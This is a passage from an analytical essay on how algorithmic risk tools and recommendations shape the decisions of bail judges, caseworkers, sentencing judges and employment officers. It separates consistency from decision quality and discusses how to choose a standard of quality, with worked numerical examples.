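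She also checks obviously low-risk cases, a test that does not depend on the 80%. These defendants, 7% of cases, were charged with a misdemeanour and scored 0 points, meaning they had no pending case, no convictions and no missed court dates. A judge could tell from the phone call that such a person was low risk, so the label "low risk" added almost no information. Yet lenient decisions for this group rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. This is strong evidence that the recommendation affected decisions in some way other than by informing judges about risk.

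The judges' behavior is weaker evidence that they were influenced by concern about blame. They would have behaved the same way if they thought a statute ought to be obeyed, or if they didn't want to give a reason for refusing. Albright supports the blame explanation with anecdotes. Judges in New York City said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to, and a district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail, contrary to his risk assessment, killed someone. She claims only that the results are consistent with reduced liability. In her abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website, she writes that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions", which would cover the other explanations too.

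Lenient decisions rose in Kentucky, but a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) describes the reform's effect on incarceration as little or none. Both findings can be true, because many defendants who are asked for money bail pay it and leave. A judge can therefore stop asking for it without changing who is in jail.

### Judges before an election

Concern about blame should affect decisions more when more people are watching. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) tests this on bail judges who face competitive partisan elections. The data cover 38,953 hearings from November 2016 to July 2019 and 55 judges, 17 of whom were up for re-election in 2017. The algorithmic tool recommended detention in a fifth of cases.

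Just before the election, judges who were up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. A tool's scores do not become more informative before a vote, so new information cannot explain the change.

Fear of blame can explain why a judge follows more recommendations to detain as an election approaches, but it may have had the same effect without the recommendations. If an election raises the blame for any crime by a released defendant from 5 to 6, the highest risk at which the judge will release someone falls from 20% to about 17%, whatever the tool recommends. Defendants she had been releasing against a recommendation to detain may often have been close to that limit, so they would be among the first she stopped releasing. A sharper test would compare detention rates for defendants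 with almost identical scores on either side of the tool's cut-off, before the election and at other times. If releasing someone against a recommendation attracts extra blame, the gap in detention rates should widen as the vote approaches.

The study also suggests that judges' fear of overriding a tool is limited. Over the whole period, judges released 67% of the defendants whom the tool had recommended detaining and detained only about 12% of those it had recommended releasing, according to the online appendix by Angelova and colleagues. If judges in ordinary times were influenced mainly by fear of blame for ignoring a warning, they would hardly have overridden two-thirds of the tool's recommendations to detain.

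### The recommendation as a reference point

In Albright's model, a recommendation protects the judge who follows it. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model an extra loss for the judge who departs from it. If she releases a defendant against advice to detain and he commits a crime, she suffers more than she would have if the tool had made no recommendation. The recommended action is her reference point, the standard against which she measures the outcome.

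Let c₁ be the judge's loss from jailing someone who would have behaved well, and c₂ her loss from releasing someone who commits a crime. Without a tool, she releases anyone whose risk is at or below c₁/(c₁ + c₂). If the tool recommends detention and a mistake against its advice adds Δ to her loss, the cut-off becomes c₁/(c₁ + c₂ + Δ). With c₁ = 1, c₂ = 4 and Δ = 3, it falls from 20% to 12.5%. The recommendation affects her decision in two ways, because she also revises her estimate of the risk in light of it before applying the lower cut-off.

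McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons why Δ might exist. The first is institutional, since a bad outcome can lead to an audit or a malpractice suit, and a doctor who ignored the tool will find it harder to defend herself. The second is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. An experimenter could separate the two by letting professionals decide some cases that nobody will review, where only loss aversion would still apply.

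The model also allows an extra institutional penalty for jailing someone against a recommendation to release, but McLaughlin and Spiess point out that this penalty is probably small, since nobody can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. Fear of an audit therefore explains why a judge would follow advice to detain much better than why Kentucky's judges followed advice to release. Something else must have influenced them, such as the protection in Albright's model or loss aversion.

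How much harm the reference point does depends on how good the tool is. In one of their examples, the judge's evidence is one number and the tool's is another, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a release has a bad outcome if the two add up to 1 or more. The tool recommends detention when its number is above one half. With the costs above, their formulas give an expected loss of 0.40 per case for the judge alone and 0.20 if she uses the recommendation sensibly. If Δ is so large that she never releases anyone against advice to detain, she overuses the tool, but her expected loss is 0.225, still far lower than without it. If the tool's recommendations were random, they would distort her decisions without informing them, and she would do worse than alone.

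An institution could also test the model by randomising whether professionals see a recommendation in borderline cases, where the tool has little to offer and the professional's private information matters most. If a recommendation only informs people, hiding it can only make their decisions worse. If it also acts as a reference point, hiding it in these cases could improve their decisions.

### Automation bias, workload and the cost of an override

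Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. A judge who fears blame may notice that a recommendation is wrong and follow it anyway, whereas someone with automation bias does not notice the error. An institution can test for automation bias by inserting a few recommendations with errors that are obvious from the case file, such as a conviction belonging to someone else with the same name. It would then correct the errors before any decision takes effect. If professionals miss those errors more often than colleagues who review the same files without a recommendation, automation bias is the likely reason.

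Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, ran an online experiment in which 292 people made predictions with a recommendation from an algorithm or from another person. Some could adjust the recommendation and others had to accept it. Those who could adjust it were less likely to intervene when it was least accurate, although human monitors are meant to correct such recommendations. Automation bias may explain this, or participants may have been unable to tell which recommendations were bad, in which case more careful checking would not have helped. The participants had no professional training or career at stake, so a judge or doctor might do better, or might have additional reasons to follow the recommendation.

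Heavy workloads can also lead people who know how to check a recommendation to follow it without checking. If this is happening, the same people will agree with the tool more often on busy days than on quiet ones, for similar cases. The tool's accuracy and the blame for a mistake do not change with the length of the queue, so they would not explain the rise. The comparison is more reliable when a rota assigns cases without regard to their difficulty, because otherwise busy days may have easier cases.

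An override may also take time or require permission. In Kentucky it took a few words on the telephone, while in Sweden some deviations have depended on a committee's approval. An institution can measure the effect of such requirements by changing the procedure but not the recommendation, for example by removing a mandatory form for a random half of its staff. If overrides rise in that half, some of the earlier agreement came from reluctance to fill in the form. The additional overrides should mostly be in cases where the professional disagrees only mildly, since someone with a strong objection will usually complete a form.

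### Orders to conform

Sometimes professionals follow a tool because their managers tell them to. In November 2023 the health-news outlet STAT reported on an algorithm that naviHealth, a company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, used to forecast how long patients would need rehabilitation after leaving hospital. According to internal documents STAT described, managers set a target for staff to keep stays within 3% of the forecast and later tightened it to 1%, which is less than five hours on a 20-day forecast. Such a target leaves staff almost no discretion in an individual case, although they could offset one patient's longer stay with another's shorter one if managers looked only at averages.

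UnitedHealth replied that it used the tool as a guide for informing families and care providers, not to decide coverage. Patients' families filed a proposed class action in a federal court in Minnesota the same month. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several of their claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true.

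An evaluator who measured only agreement at such a company could easily conclude that its staff trusted the forecasts. The quickest way to check is to read the performance targets and ask what happens to people who miss them. The decisions may also show that staff are following orders. If staff may deviate by up to 3%, and many of them want to deviate by more, lengths of stay will cluster at the edge of the permitted range. When the company tightens the target to 1%, the cluster will move to the new limit, even though the forecasts have not improved.

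### Why professionals depart from recommendations

Private information is the best reason to override a tool, but professionals also do so because they distrust it. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it performs better than the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that seeing an algorithm make mistakes put people off relying on it. People who had watched it make forecasts, including those who had seen it beat a human forecaster, were less willing to rely on it than people who had not.

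Aversion of this kind should lower agreement generally after a well-known error, even in cases where that error is irrelevant, whereas private information would produce departures only in the cases it concerned. But aversion is not universal. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, people chose the algorithm over an equally accurate human 66% of the time, and being able to adjust its recommendation raised that share by 7 percentage points.

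Another problem is selective adherence, in which a professional follows the tool for some people and not for others, or only when it confirms what she already thinks. In a summary of research on judges' resistance to algorithms, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that judges follow recommendations inconsistently for different types of defendants. For example, Virginia's judges spared many young defendants the harsher sentences that the tool implied.

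A difference in override rates between two groups does not establish selective adherence. Judges may have more private information about one group, or the tool may be less accurate for it. A better test is to randomize whether judges see the recommendation and measure its effect separately for each group, among people with the same score. Even this test does not establish whether judges had a good reason for responding differently to the two groups.

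### What child-welfare workers said about the scores

Records of decisions rarely show why someone ignored a tool, and people interviewed later may misremember. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of the meetings in which teams of caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. The transcripts cover 207 reports discussed in 41 meetings. Some teams, chosen at random, could see a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of being removed from home within two years. A regression model calculated the score from administrative records. These teams were supposed to discuss the report before looking at the score, and then make a final decision.

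The caseworkers accepted scores that matched their view, and Eiermann and colleagues saw no case in which anyone criticised one. One caseworker said, "If your decision is supported, and it's not the opposite, you're good."

The professionals ignored scores in the middle of the range. One called a 12 "a very neutral number" and another called middling scores useless. The screen also displayed the percentage of children removed at each score, which they could have used to interpret a 12, but they discussed only the score. Children who scored below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal and those who scored 20 had a 35% chance, so a 12 was far from the midpoint between safety and certain harm, though it may have looked like one.

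When the score contradicted caseworkers' judgment, they found reasons to discount it. They argued that the tool relied too much on a family's history, gave too much weight to particular facts such as alcohol use, or lacked context. Some of these objections were sound. The tool did not use the current report, so it could not account for an injury the day before or a recent divorce. Other objections rested on a mistake about how the tool worked. Caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the model did not include parents' criminal records. A caseworker who dismisses a high score as the result of an old drink-driving charge is therefore dismissing a warning that must have been based on other information.

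Only two decisions changed because of a score. In one, the team had decided not to investigate a report of physical abuse, but after seeing a score of 16 they reconsidered some cuts that could have been scratches. In the other, the team decided because of a score of 20 to alert the colleagues already handling another report about the same child. Both changes were towards more intervention. The blame mechanism appeared in another discussion, where caseworkers worried that a supervisor might overturn their decision not to investigate "because of the score".

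Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant association between scores and decisions, which they treat as confirmation that the scores had little influence. This is weaker evidence than the transcripts. If the scores and the caseworkers' decisions had both tracked danger to the child, they should have been associated even if the scores had no influence. The missing association may therefore mean that the scores reflected long-term risk while the caseworkers judged the current allegation. The estimate is also imprecise. Given its standard error, the odds of an investigation could be anywhere from about 60% lower to 80% higher for a child who scores ten points more.

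In Douglas County, when caseworkers saw the score may have mattered as much as their opinion of the tool. They had already reached a decision through discussion when the score arrived, and a team that has just agreed on a decision has a reason to find fault with a score that conflicts with it. In Northampton County, where supervisors received the score with the case records, decisions about the highest-risk children did change. The two counties differ in other ways, including who made the decision and at what stage, so the comparison is only suggestive. A county could test the explanation cheaply by randomising whether its teams see the score before or after their discussion.

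A tool that reads the report itself, as a language model could, would remove the caseworkers' soundest objection. It would not necessarily change more decisions, because the Douglas County teams had three kinds of objection and used whichever one fitted the score.

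## Separating consistency from decision quality

Caseworkers who follow the same score will agree more often, whether or not the score is any good. Agreement is easier to measure than quality, because you can count how often two people gave the same answer without knowing the right one. An institution may therefore report that a tool has made decisions more consistent and leave readers to assume that the decisions are also better.

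### Four kinds of consistency

When a court says its bail decisions are consistent, it could mean that judges usually do what the tool recommends. The court can calculate how often they do so, known as the agreement rate, from its own records.

Consistency could also mean that different judges would decide the same case the same way. The records alone can't show this, since normally only one judge decides each case. To measure this, the court has to give several judges the same file or compare judges whose caseloads are similar on average.

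Third, each judge may be consistent over time. To check, the court can give a judge a file she decided a few months ago, with the names and dates changed so she doesn't recognise it, and see whether she reaches the same decision.

Finally, the court could mean that two defendants who are the same in every way that ought to matter get the same decision. Someone first has to decide what ought to matter. The court can then give judges pairs of files that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the defendant's neighbourhood, and count how often the decision changes.

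A court can have some of these kinds of consistency without the others. If every judge jails defendants from one neighbourhood and releases otherwise identical defendants from another, the judges agree with each other and each decides the same way every time, but they don't treat like cases alike. Judges can also be highly consistent with each other while their agreement rate with the tool is low, if they all reject its recommendations in the same cases.

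### Noise audits

Noise is unwanted variation between decisions about the same case. In a noise audit, several professionals independently decide the same cases, and the auditor measures how much their decisions differ. Differences in caseload can't explain the spread, because everyone has the same cases.

The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, ran an early audit of this kind in 1974 with judges from New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, cites its finding that one defendant would have received three years from one judge and twenty from another.

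An institution can use the same method to test a tool. For each file, it shows the recommendation to a random half of the professionals and compares how often pairs agree with and without it. Ten judges who decide the same file form 45 pairs, so even a small staff can provide a lot of evidence, although the pairs overlap and are not independent. The institution can also include a few obviously wrong recommendations, as in the test for automation bias. If agreement rises on those files too, the recommendations are leading professionals to make the same mistakes.

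The main weakness of a noise audit is that the decisions have no real consequences. The judges also see no defendant, hear no lawyers and know that their answers will be compared, so they may be more or less consistent than they are in court.

Quasi-random assignment avoids this problem because it uses real decisions. If a rota gives judges similar caseloads and one judge's sentences are much longer on average, the difference probably comes from the judge. But comparing averages tends to understate how much judges disagree. One judge may be harsh on drug offences and lenient on fraud while another is the opposite, and their averages could be identical even if they disagreed on every case.

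### Matching similar cases in Texas

Researchers can also search records of real decisions for cases that look alike. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, did this with about 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. They studied the magistrates' own habits rather than the effect of a tool. The magistrates could release a defendant on a personal bond or demand a secured bond, which requires money.

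For each pair of magistrates, Manchanda and colleagues sampled about 1,000 cases and matched each with two similar cases, one decided by the same magistrate and one by the other. Similar cases received the same decision 76% of the time when the same magistrate decided both, but only about 55% of the time when different magistrates did.

They describe 55% as close to random guessing, which would be right if magistrates granted and refused personal bonds equally often. But magistrates refused them in 82.5% of cases, and two magistrates who each refused that share at random would agree in 71% (0.825² + 0.175²). A typical magistrate could therefore come close to 76% without reading the files. The 55% is harder to explain, because it is lower than 71%. The comparison counts every pair of magistrates equally, so those with few cases may have lowered the figure by granting personal bonds much more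 often than the busy ones. The decision does seem to depend on who hears the case, but the two percentages don't show whether magistrates apply different rules to the facts or differ only in how lenient they are overall.

The matching also depends on what the database records. Two defendants in Harris County faced the same class of family-assault charge. One had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, and the other had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their three-month-old child. Only the first got a personal bond. These decisions look inconsistent in data that record only the charge, even though the cases were different.

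The researchers answer the title's question with a qualified yes. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a small decision tree with factors such as age and pending cases reproduced at least 85% of decisions. However, the researchers had first removed the cases that none of their good models could predict, about 18% of the total. For one magistrate, the best simple model was right 66% of the time before the removal, and a similar model was right 92% of the time after it. The researchers read 100 of the removed cases and traced them all to form errors, charges in other counties, or details that the magistrate knew but the database lacked. They call all of this noise, but the charges in other counties and the extra details are private information.

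The study has no data on what defendants did after release, so it can't show whether any magistrate's rule was a good one. But it can show a court where its magistrates differ. For example, models of two magistrates predicted different decisions for 94% of defendants aged 24 or younger. Those two should probably discuss how they treat young defendants.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

In a hypothetical set of cases, each case has two possible decisions, one of which is right. Each professional is right in 75% of cases, and a tool is right in 70%. The professionals' errors are independent of one another and of the tool's errors.

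In a hypothetical example, professionals each answer a yes-or-no question correctly in 75% of cases, a tool does so in 70%, and all their errors are independent. Two professionals match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 62.5% of cases (0.75² + 0.25²). A professional matches the tool in 60% (0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30). If the professionals all start following the tool, they match one another in every case, but their accuracy falls from 75% to 70%.

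| | Professionals decide alone | All follow the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Two professionals match | 62.5% | 100% |
| A professional matches the tool | 60% | 100% |
| A decision is right | 75% | 70% |
| A majority of three reviewers is right | 84% | 70% |

Both measures of agreement are now perfect, but 5 more decisions in every 100 are wrong. (In the Wisconsin bail trial, agreement with the tool rose and accuracy did not.)

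The loss is bigger when several people review a case. If three independent reviewers are each right 75% of the time, the probability that at least two are right, and so that the majority decision is right, is 0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25, or about 84%. Three reviewers who follow the same tool make the same mistakes, so the second and third don't improve accuracy. An appeal to a judge who sees the same recommendation has the same problem.

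Agreement also becomes weaker evidence that a decision is right. When two independent professionals agree, they are right 90% of the time (0.5625/0.625), so a manager can reasonably take their agreement as a good sign. Once both follow the tool, they agree on every decision and are right 70% of the time.

The damage comes from professionals sharing the tool's errors rather than from the tool's slightly lower accuracy. If two professionals decided without seeing the recommendation and the tool had the third vote, the majority would be right in 82.5% of cases, almost as often as a majority of three professionals would be.

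Real professionals rarely make independent errors, because they have similar training and may all believe the same misleading police report. A panel of three would therefore usually be right in fewer than 84% of cases. A tool that was right in 85% of cases would also change the conclusion, because following it would produce more correct decisions than even the panel of three.

### Bias and noise

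Many decisions are amounts rather than yes or no, such as the length of a sentence. For these, a standard formula separates the part of the error that consistency can remove from the part it can't:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias here is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors around that average. Mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared because each error is the bias plus a random part that averages zero. When we square the errors and take the average, the term that multiplies the two parts is therefore zero.

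Suppose each case had an agreed correct sentence, and judges were on average 2 months too harsh, with noise (the standard deviation of their errors) of 10 months. Their mean squared error would be 2² + 10² = 104. A tool that made judges 8 months too harsh on average but cut the noise to 2 months would lower the error to 8² + 2² = 68, even though it quadrupled the bias. If another tool led every judge to give the same sentence in the same case, but that sentence was always 11 months too long, the noise would be zero and the error would be 121, higher than without a tool. A tool that eliminated noise would improve on these judges only if its bias were below about 10.2 months, the square root of 104.

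An institution needs to know the right sentence to measure bias, but not to measure noise, which is the spread of decisions around their own average. A noise audit could therefore show that a tool had cut noise from 10 to zero, but not whether overall error had fallen or risen. If error is bias squared plus noise squared, it would fall from 104 to 4 if bias stayed at 2, but rise to 121 if bias grew from 2 to 11.

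A simple average can also hide a tool's errors. If a tool recommends 11 months too much for half of defendants and 11 months too little for the other half, its average error is zero, but everyone gets the wrong sentence. Researchers therefore have to calculate and square the bias for each case, or at least each type of case, before averaging it.

Averaging several opinions reduces noise but not shared bias. The average of four independent judges from the example would have a noise of 5 and a mean squared error of 2² + 5² = 29, less than half the steadier tool's. Averaging any number of judges who used that tool could not bring the error below 64, because they would all be 8 months too harsh on average. But four judges per case are expensive, and a court that can afford only one may do better with the tool.

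Squaring the errors is a choice. It makes one error of 10 months as bad as four errors of 5 months, and a sentence that is a year too long as bad as one that is a year too short. Someone who thinks excessive sentences are worse should give them more weight, which would count against both tools in the example.

### Whether consistency has value of its own

A defendant who gets twenty years where another judge would have given three has grounds for complaint even if nobody knows the right sentence, because the difference has nothing to do with what he did. The federal judge Marvin Frankel, whom Yang quotes, called judges' almost unchecked power over sentences "terrifying and intolerable". Consistency also makes decisions predictable, so a lawyer can tell a client what to expect from a guilty plea. It makes decisions easier to review too, because a court that finds a mistake in a shared rule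 can correct it for everyone at once.

Consistent decisions can still be wrong. A person wrongly jailed is no better off because the court also wrongly jails everyone like him. Uniform errors may also be worse for the people they affect. If judges' mistakes are random, a person who gets a wrong decision at one hearing may get a correct one at the next. If every judge follows a tool that is wrong about him, he will get the wrong decision each time.

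A mistake in a shared rule is easier to correct once someone notices it, but disagreement between professionals is one of the main ways people notice such mistakes. When one judge releases the sort of defendant her colleagues detain, her decision provides evidence about what happens to such people after release. That evidence would not exist if every judge followed a rule to detain them.

The case for consistency is strongest when two arrangements are about equally accurate, or when reasonable people disagree about the right answer and mainly want the same one for everybody. In the earlier example, perfect consistency added 5 wrong decisions in every 100. An institution might accept those errors, but it should say so rather than present the consistency as a gain in quality.

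### Sentencing guidelines and uneven adherence

As with the lenient and strict bail judges earlier, a recommendation can make professionals' decisions less consistent if they give it different weight. Suppose one judge would give 22 months and another 26, and the recommendation is 36. If both move halfway towards it, they give 29 and 31, and the gap falls from 4 months to 2. If only the harsher judge moves halfway, they give 22 and 31, and the gap grows to 9.

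The US federal sentencing guidelines, a published set of rules rather than a statistical prediction, are the best-documented example. In 1984, Congress created a commission to write them because similar offenders were getting very different sentences. Judges normally had to sentence within the recommended range until *United States v. Booker* (2005), when the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory. In 2007, the Court made sentences outside the range harder to overturn on appeal.

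The mandatory guidelines seem to have made judges' sentencing more consistent. Yang cites a study of 25 cities by Anderson, Kling and Stith, in which the expected sentencing gap between two judges fell from 4.9 months in 1986–87, or 17% of the average sentence, to 3.9 months in 1988–93, or 11%. These figures imply that the average sentence grew from about 29 months to about 35. The gap measures only how much judges differ, so its decline doesn't show whether the longer sentences were better.

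After *Booker*, the differences between judges grew again. Yang compared judges who were randomly assigned cases between 2000 and 2009. Before the ruling, a judge one standard deviation harsher than average gave sentences 2.6 months longer than the average judge. After the 2007 decisions, the difference was 5.3 months.

To compare these results with the earlier study, we can convert them into an expected gap between two judges. If judges' severity follows a bell curve, that gap is about 1.13 times the standard deviation, or 2.9 months before *Booker* and 6.0 months after 2007. The second figure is larger than the earlier study's 4.9 months from before the guidelines existed. The studies cover different courts and use different methods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that judges may have differed at least as much under advisory guidelines as they did without guidelines.

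Uneven adherence to the guidelines probably explains part of the increase. Yang describes a study of ten judges in Boston by Ryan Scott. Some continued to sentence below the guideline range in about 16% of cases, as they had before *Booker*, while others did so in up to 53%. The gap between lenient and harsh judges exceeded two years in cases without a mandatory minimum. In the published version of her study, *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2014), Yang adds that judges appointed after *Booker* seem less anchored to the guidelines than those who had worked under the mandatory system. If so, disparities may keep growing as the earlier appointees retire.

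The pattern also appears outside Boston. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) compares judges in the same city by how far their sentences are, on average, above or below the guideline minimum. Criminal Legal News' *If You're Unlucky or Black, Your Prison Sentence Could Be 63 Percent* reports that the spread grew in 25 of 30 cities after *Booker*. The Commission's measure also relies on averages, so it would miss a judge who is far above the minimum in half her cases and equally far below it in the rest.

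Some of what looks like disagreement between judges may come from prosecutors. Yang found that prosecutors seem to apply mandatory minimums selectively, depending on which judge has the case. A tool that advised only judges would leave those differences in place.

Whether sentences got worse after 2005 is a separate question. Baron-Evans and Stith argue in *Booker Rules* (2012) that the advisory system has been a success and that greater discretion improved racial fairness. In a 2010 survey that Yang cites, 75% of federal trial judges said the advisory system best served the purposes of sentencing, and 3% preferred the mandatory one. Judges may like having more power, so the survey is weak evidence of quality. The growing gap between judges would be evidence of lower quality only if the sentences in the guidelines were right.

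### Deviation warnings in Chinese courts

Chinese courts have gone further than most in using software to make judges' decisions more consistent. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *China* (2025), the high court of Jiangsu province has a platform that predicts a sentence from the case file and compares it with the judge's sentence to calculate a "deviance ratio". The platform issues a warning if the ratio exceeds a fixed threshold. For example, if the ratio is the difference between the two sentences divided by the predicted one, a 26-month sentence would have a ratio of 30% when the platform had predicted 20 months.

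The courts' rationale for such warnings is reasonable. *中国法院信息化发展报告* (2017), a report on the computerisation of Chinese courts, points out that a judge can know only a limited number of cases, which makes it hard to decide similar cases the same way across the country. A judge who is warned that her sentence is unusual may find that she has made a mistake.

A warning can pressure a judge as well as inform her. In *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, Luo (2026) reports, from fieldwork and court documents, that judges must justify deviations to their court's leadership before proceeding. A judge may therefore conform to avoid trouble or blame even if she still thinks her sentence was right. One provincial high court described the change as a move to "algorithm-watching-person", and judges in a Jiangsu court that uses software to draft whole judgments called the result "multiple-choice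 justice".

Luo also describes a duty to search for similar cases before ruling. According to China Justice Observer, the Supreme People's Court's guidance requires a search in only four circumstances, such as when the judges on a panel disagree about the law, because judges don't have time to search in every case. Local courts may require more.

A warning system responds when a judge gives different sentences in cases the software classes as similar. It misses the opposite error, giving the usual sentence to someone whose situation is very unusual, because the deviance ratio is then low. Lim and Akdemir (2026) make a similar point about Chinese sentencing software in *Same Words, Different Worlds*: a sentence can be correct within the system and still arguably unsuitable for the particular defendant.

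The past judgments used as the benchmark are also a problem. Lim and Akdemir note that officials leave some controversial cases out of the public database, and Stern, Liebman and colleagues warn in *Automating Fairness?* (2021) that the data are incomplete and the algorithms often untested. The benchmark may also reinforce itself. If judges change their sentences to avoid warnings, those sentences enter the database and make the usual sentence look more firmly established. A later fall in warnings would then not be evidence that the original benchmark was right.

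Wu and Lin (2026), in *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, provide some of the few numbers on such systems in their study of Shanghai's "206" system, which uses machine learning on past verdicts to suggest sentences to prosecutors and judges. Judges accepted 75.8% of prosecutors' sentencing recommendations when prosecutors had used the system and 65.6% when they had not. This measures only how often prosecutors and judges agree, though Wu and Lin count the increase among the system's genuine improvements. If both rely on the same software, they will agree more often even when it is wrong, as the reviewers in the earlier example did. Prosecutors may also have used the system more in simple cases, which would raise the acceptance rate even if the software had no effect. Wu and Lin also found that prosecutors struggled to depart from a number once they had seen it, even when the facts might have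 justified doing so.

People disagree about these systems partly because they disagree about what courts are for. In *Fairness and justice through automation in China's smart courts*, Papagianneas and Junius (2023) find that official documents strongly emphasize applying rules and procedures consistently, and treat this as a means to social stability and the Party's legitimacy. By that standard, fewer deviations are a success almost by definition. A defence lawyer who wants the right sentence for one client would need other evidence. Wu and Lin report that defence lawyers have no access to the 206 system and often don't know that prosecutors are using it.

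## Choosing a standard of quality

An employment office can't tell whether a tool has improved its decisions until it says what those decisions are meant to achieve, even if it knows that the tool has changed them and made its caseworkers more consistent. "Helping people into work" is too vague a goal to measure decisions against. Someone has to decide what counts as a job, how soon it must start, whether starting a degree course also counts as success, and whether a job counts for more when it goes to a person who was unlikely to find one.

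Reasonable people choose different standards of quality. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, studies the Swedish Public Employment Service, which uses a machine-learning model with 26 inputs to predict jobseekers' chances of finding work. The tool recommends that they either search on their own or join a programme such as coaching or training. The agency counts full-time study as a good outcome, but Rambjer's main measure is full-time work, so a jobseeker who leaves to start a degree counts as a success only for the agency. She infers full-time work from payroll tax data when someone earns at least 75% of the minimum wage in retail. The agency's data are also incomplete. When staff checked case files by hand, 20–25% contained notes about a job or a course that was missing from the registries used to train the tool.

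The office should write down its standard of quality before it compares anyone's decisions. Otherwise the evaluators, who often already have a view about the tool, can try several definitions and report the one that suits them. One page is enough. It should state the aim in ordinary words, the outcome used to measure it, the date of measurement and how bad each kind of mistake is. It should also list the parts of the aim that the outcome doesn't measure, because a tool can do harm there without lowering its score.

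### When the tool's target replaces the aim

A predictive tool's target is the recorded outcome it learned to predict. The best-known case of a badly chosen target involves a tool that health systems used to pick patients for extra help with complex conditions. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the tool predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of those selected for help, and removing the disparity would have raised their share to 46.5%.

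An ordinary accuracy check would have missed the problem. The tool predicted costs accurately for both Black and white patients, according to *dissecting algorithmic bias*, SCAN Health Plan's slides about the study.

A bad target can also distort an evaluation of the professionals. Suppose a doctor overrides the tool and enrols a very ill patient who rarely manages to get medical care. The patient's costs stay low, so an evaluator who scores decisions against costs will count the override as a mistake.

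Other targets are sensible but still omit much of what decision-makers want to know. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania receives about 15,000 calls a year about possible child abuse or neglect, and its call workers decide which ones to investigate. They want to know whether a child is at risk, but the county's tool predicts whether the child will be removed from home. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) calls this mismatch a construct gap. The county had good reasons to predict removal, which is serious and depends less on one worker's idiosyncrasies than milder outcomes do. But an agency can often protect a child without separating the family, and the label doesn't capture the risk in those cases.

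The label can make a successful intervention look like a false alarm. If a social worker's visit gets a father into treatment for his drinking and the child stays safely at home, no removal is recorded, just as if the child had never been in danger. A tool trained on such records will give similar families lower scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues also worry that call workers might investigate mainly the cases likely to end in removal, and that families would then see the agency as an adversary.

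In a trial that Stockholm University's *New Working Paper* summarises, Grimon and Mills looked at hospitalisations related to maltreatment. A child-protection agency doesn't decide who goes to hospital, so an evaluator using this measure is less likely to treat the agency's own decisions as proof that they were right. But the measure can miss badly neglected children who never go to hospital. If no single outcome is good enough, an evaluator can use several with different weaknesses and check whether they lead to the same conclusion.

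### Need and benefit

Even a perfect measure of need would not settle who should get help. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the key assumption behind the health tool is that patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from the programme. But some patients may be too ill for it to help them much.

Suppose an employment office has two candidates for one place on a course. The course would raise person A's chance of finding a job from 20% to 25%, and person B's from 50% to 70%. A has the greater need, but B would benefit more.

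Rambjer gives a formula for weighing need against benefit. Let y be someone's chance of a job without help, g the gain from help, and a the weight on need, from 0 to 1. The value of giving that person the place is

a(1 − y) + (1 − a)g

This comes to 0.8a + 0.05(1 − a) for A and 0.5a + 0.2(1 − a) for B. A ranks first only if 0.3a is greater than 0.15(1 − a), which means that a must exceed one third. The office cannot determine the right weight from data. If it cares only about the number of people in work, it sets a at zero and picks B. If it sets a at one half, it picks A and accepts about 15 fewer jobs for every 100 choices like this one.

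A tool that predicts only y ranks people by need. Rambjer shows that this ranking is also best if the gain from help always falls as the chance of a job without help rises. She presents the condition as necessary too, which is true if the ranking has to be right for every weight. The condition is too strict for a single weight. When a is one half, for example, A should come first even though B gains more. Bail meets the condition almost automatically, because jailing someone prevents more crime the more likely he was to commit a crime.

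The formula can also give the place to someone the course won't help find work. Person C has a 5% chance of a job with or without it, so the value of choosing him is 0.95a, which is higher than B's once a exceeds about 0.31. Rambjer's model allows for this by assuming that programmes have other benefits, such as skills that take time to pay off, and that these are larger for people with worse prospects. An office that doubts this could instead multiply each person's gain by a priority weight. C would then never get the place, and A would get it only if the office weighted her gain more than four times as heavily as B's.

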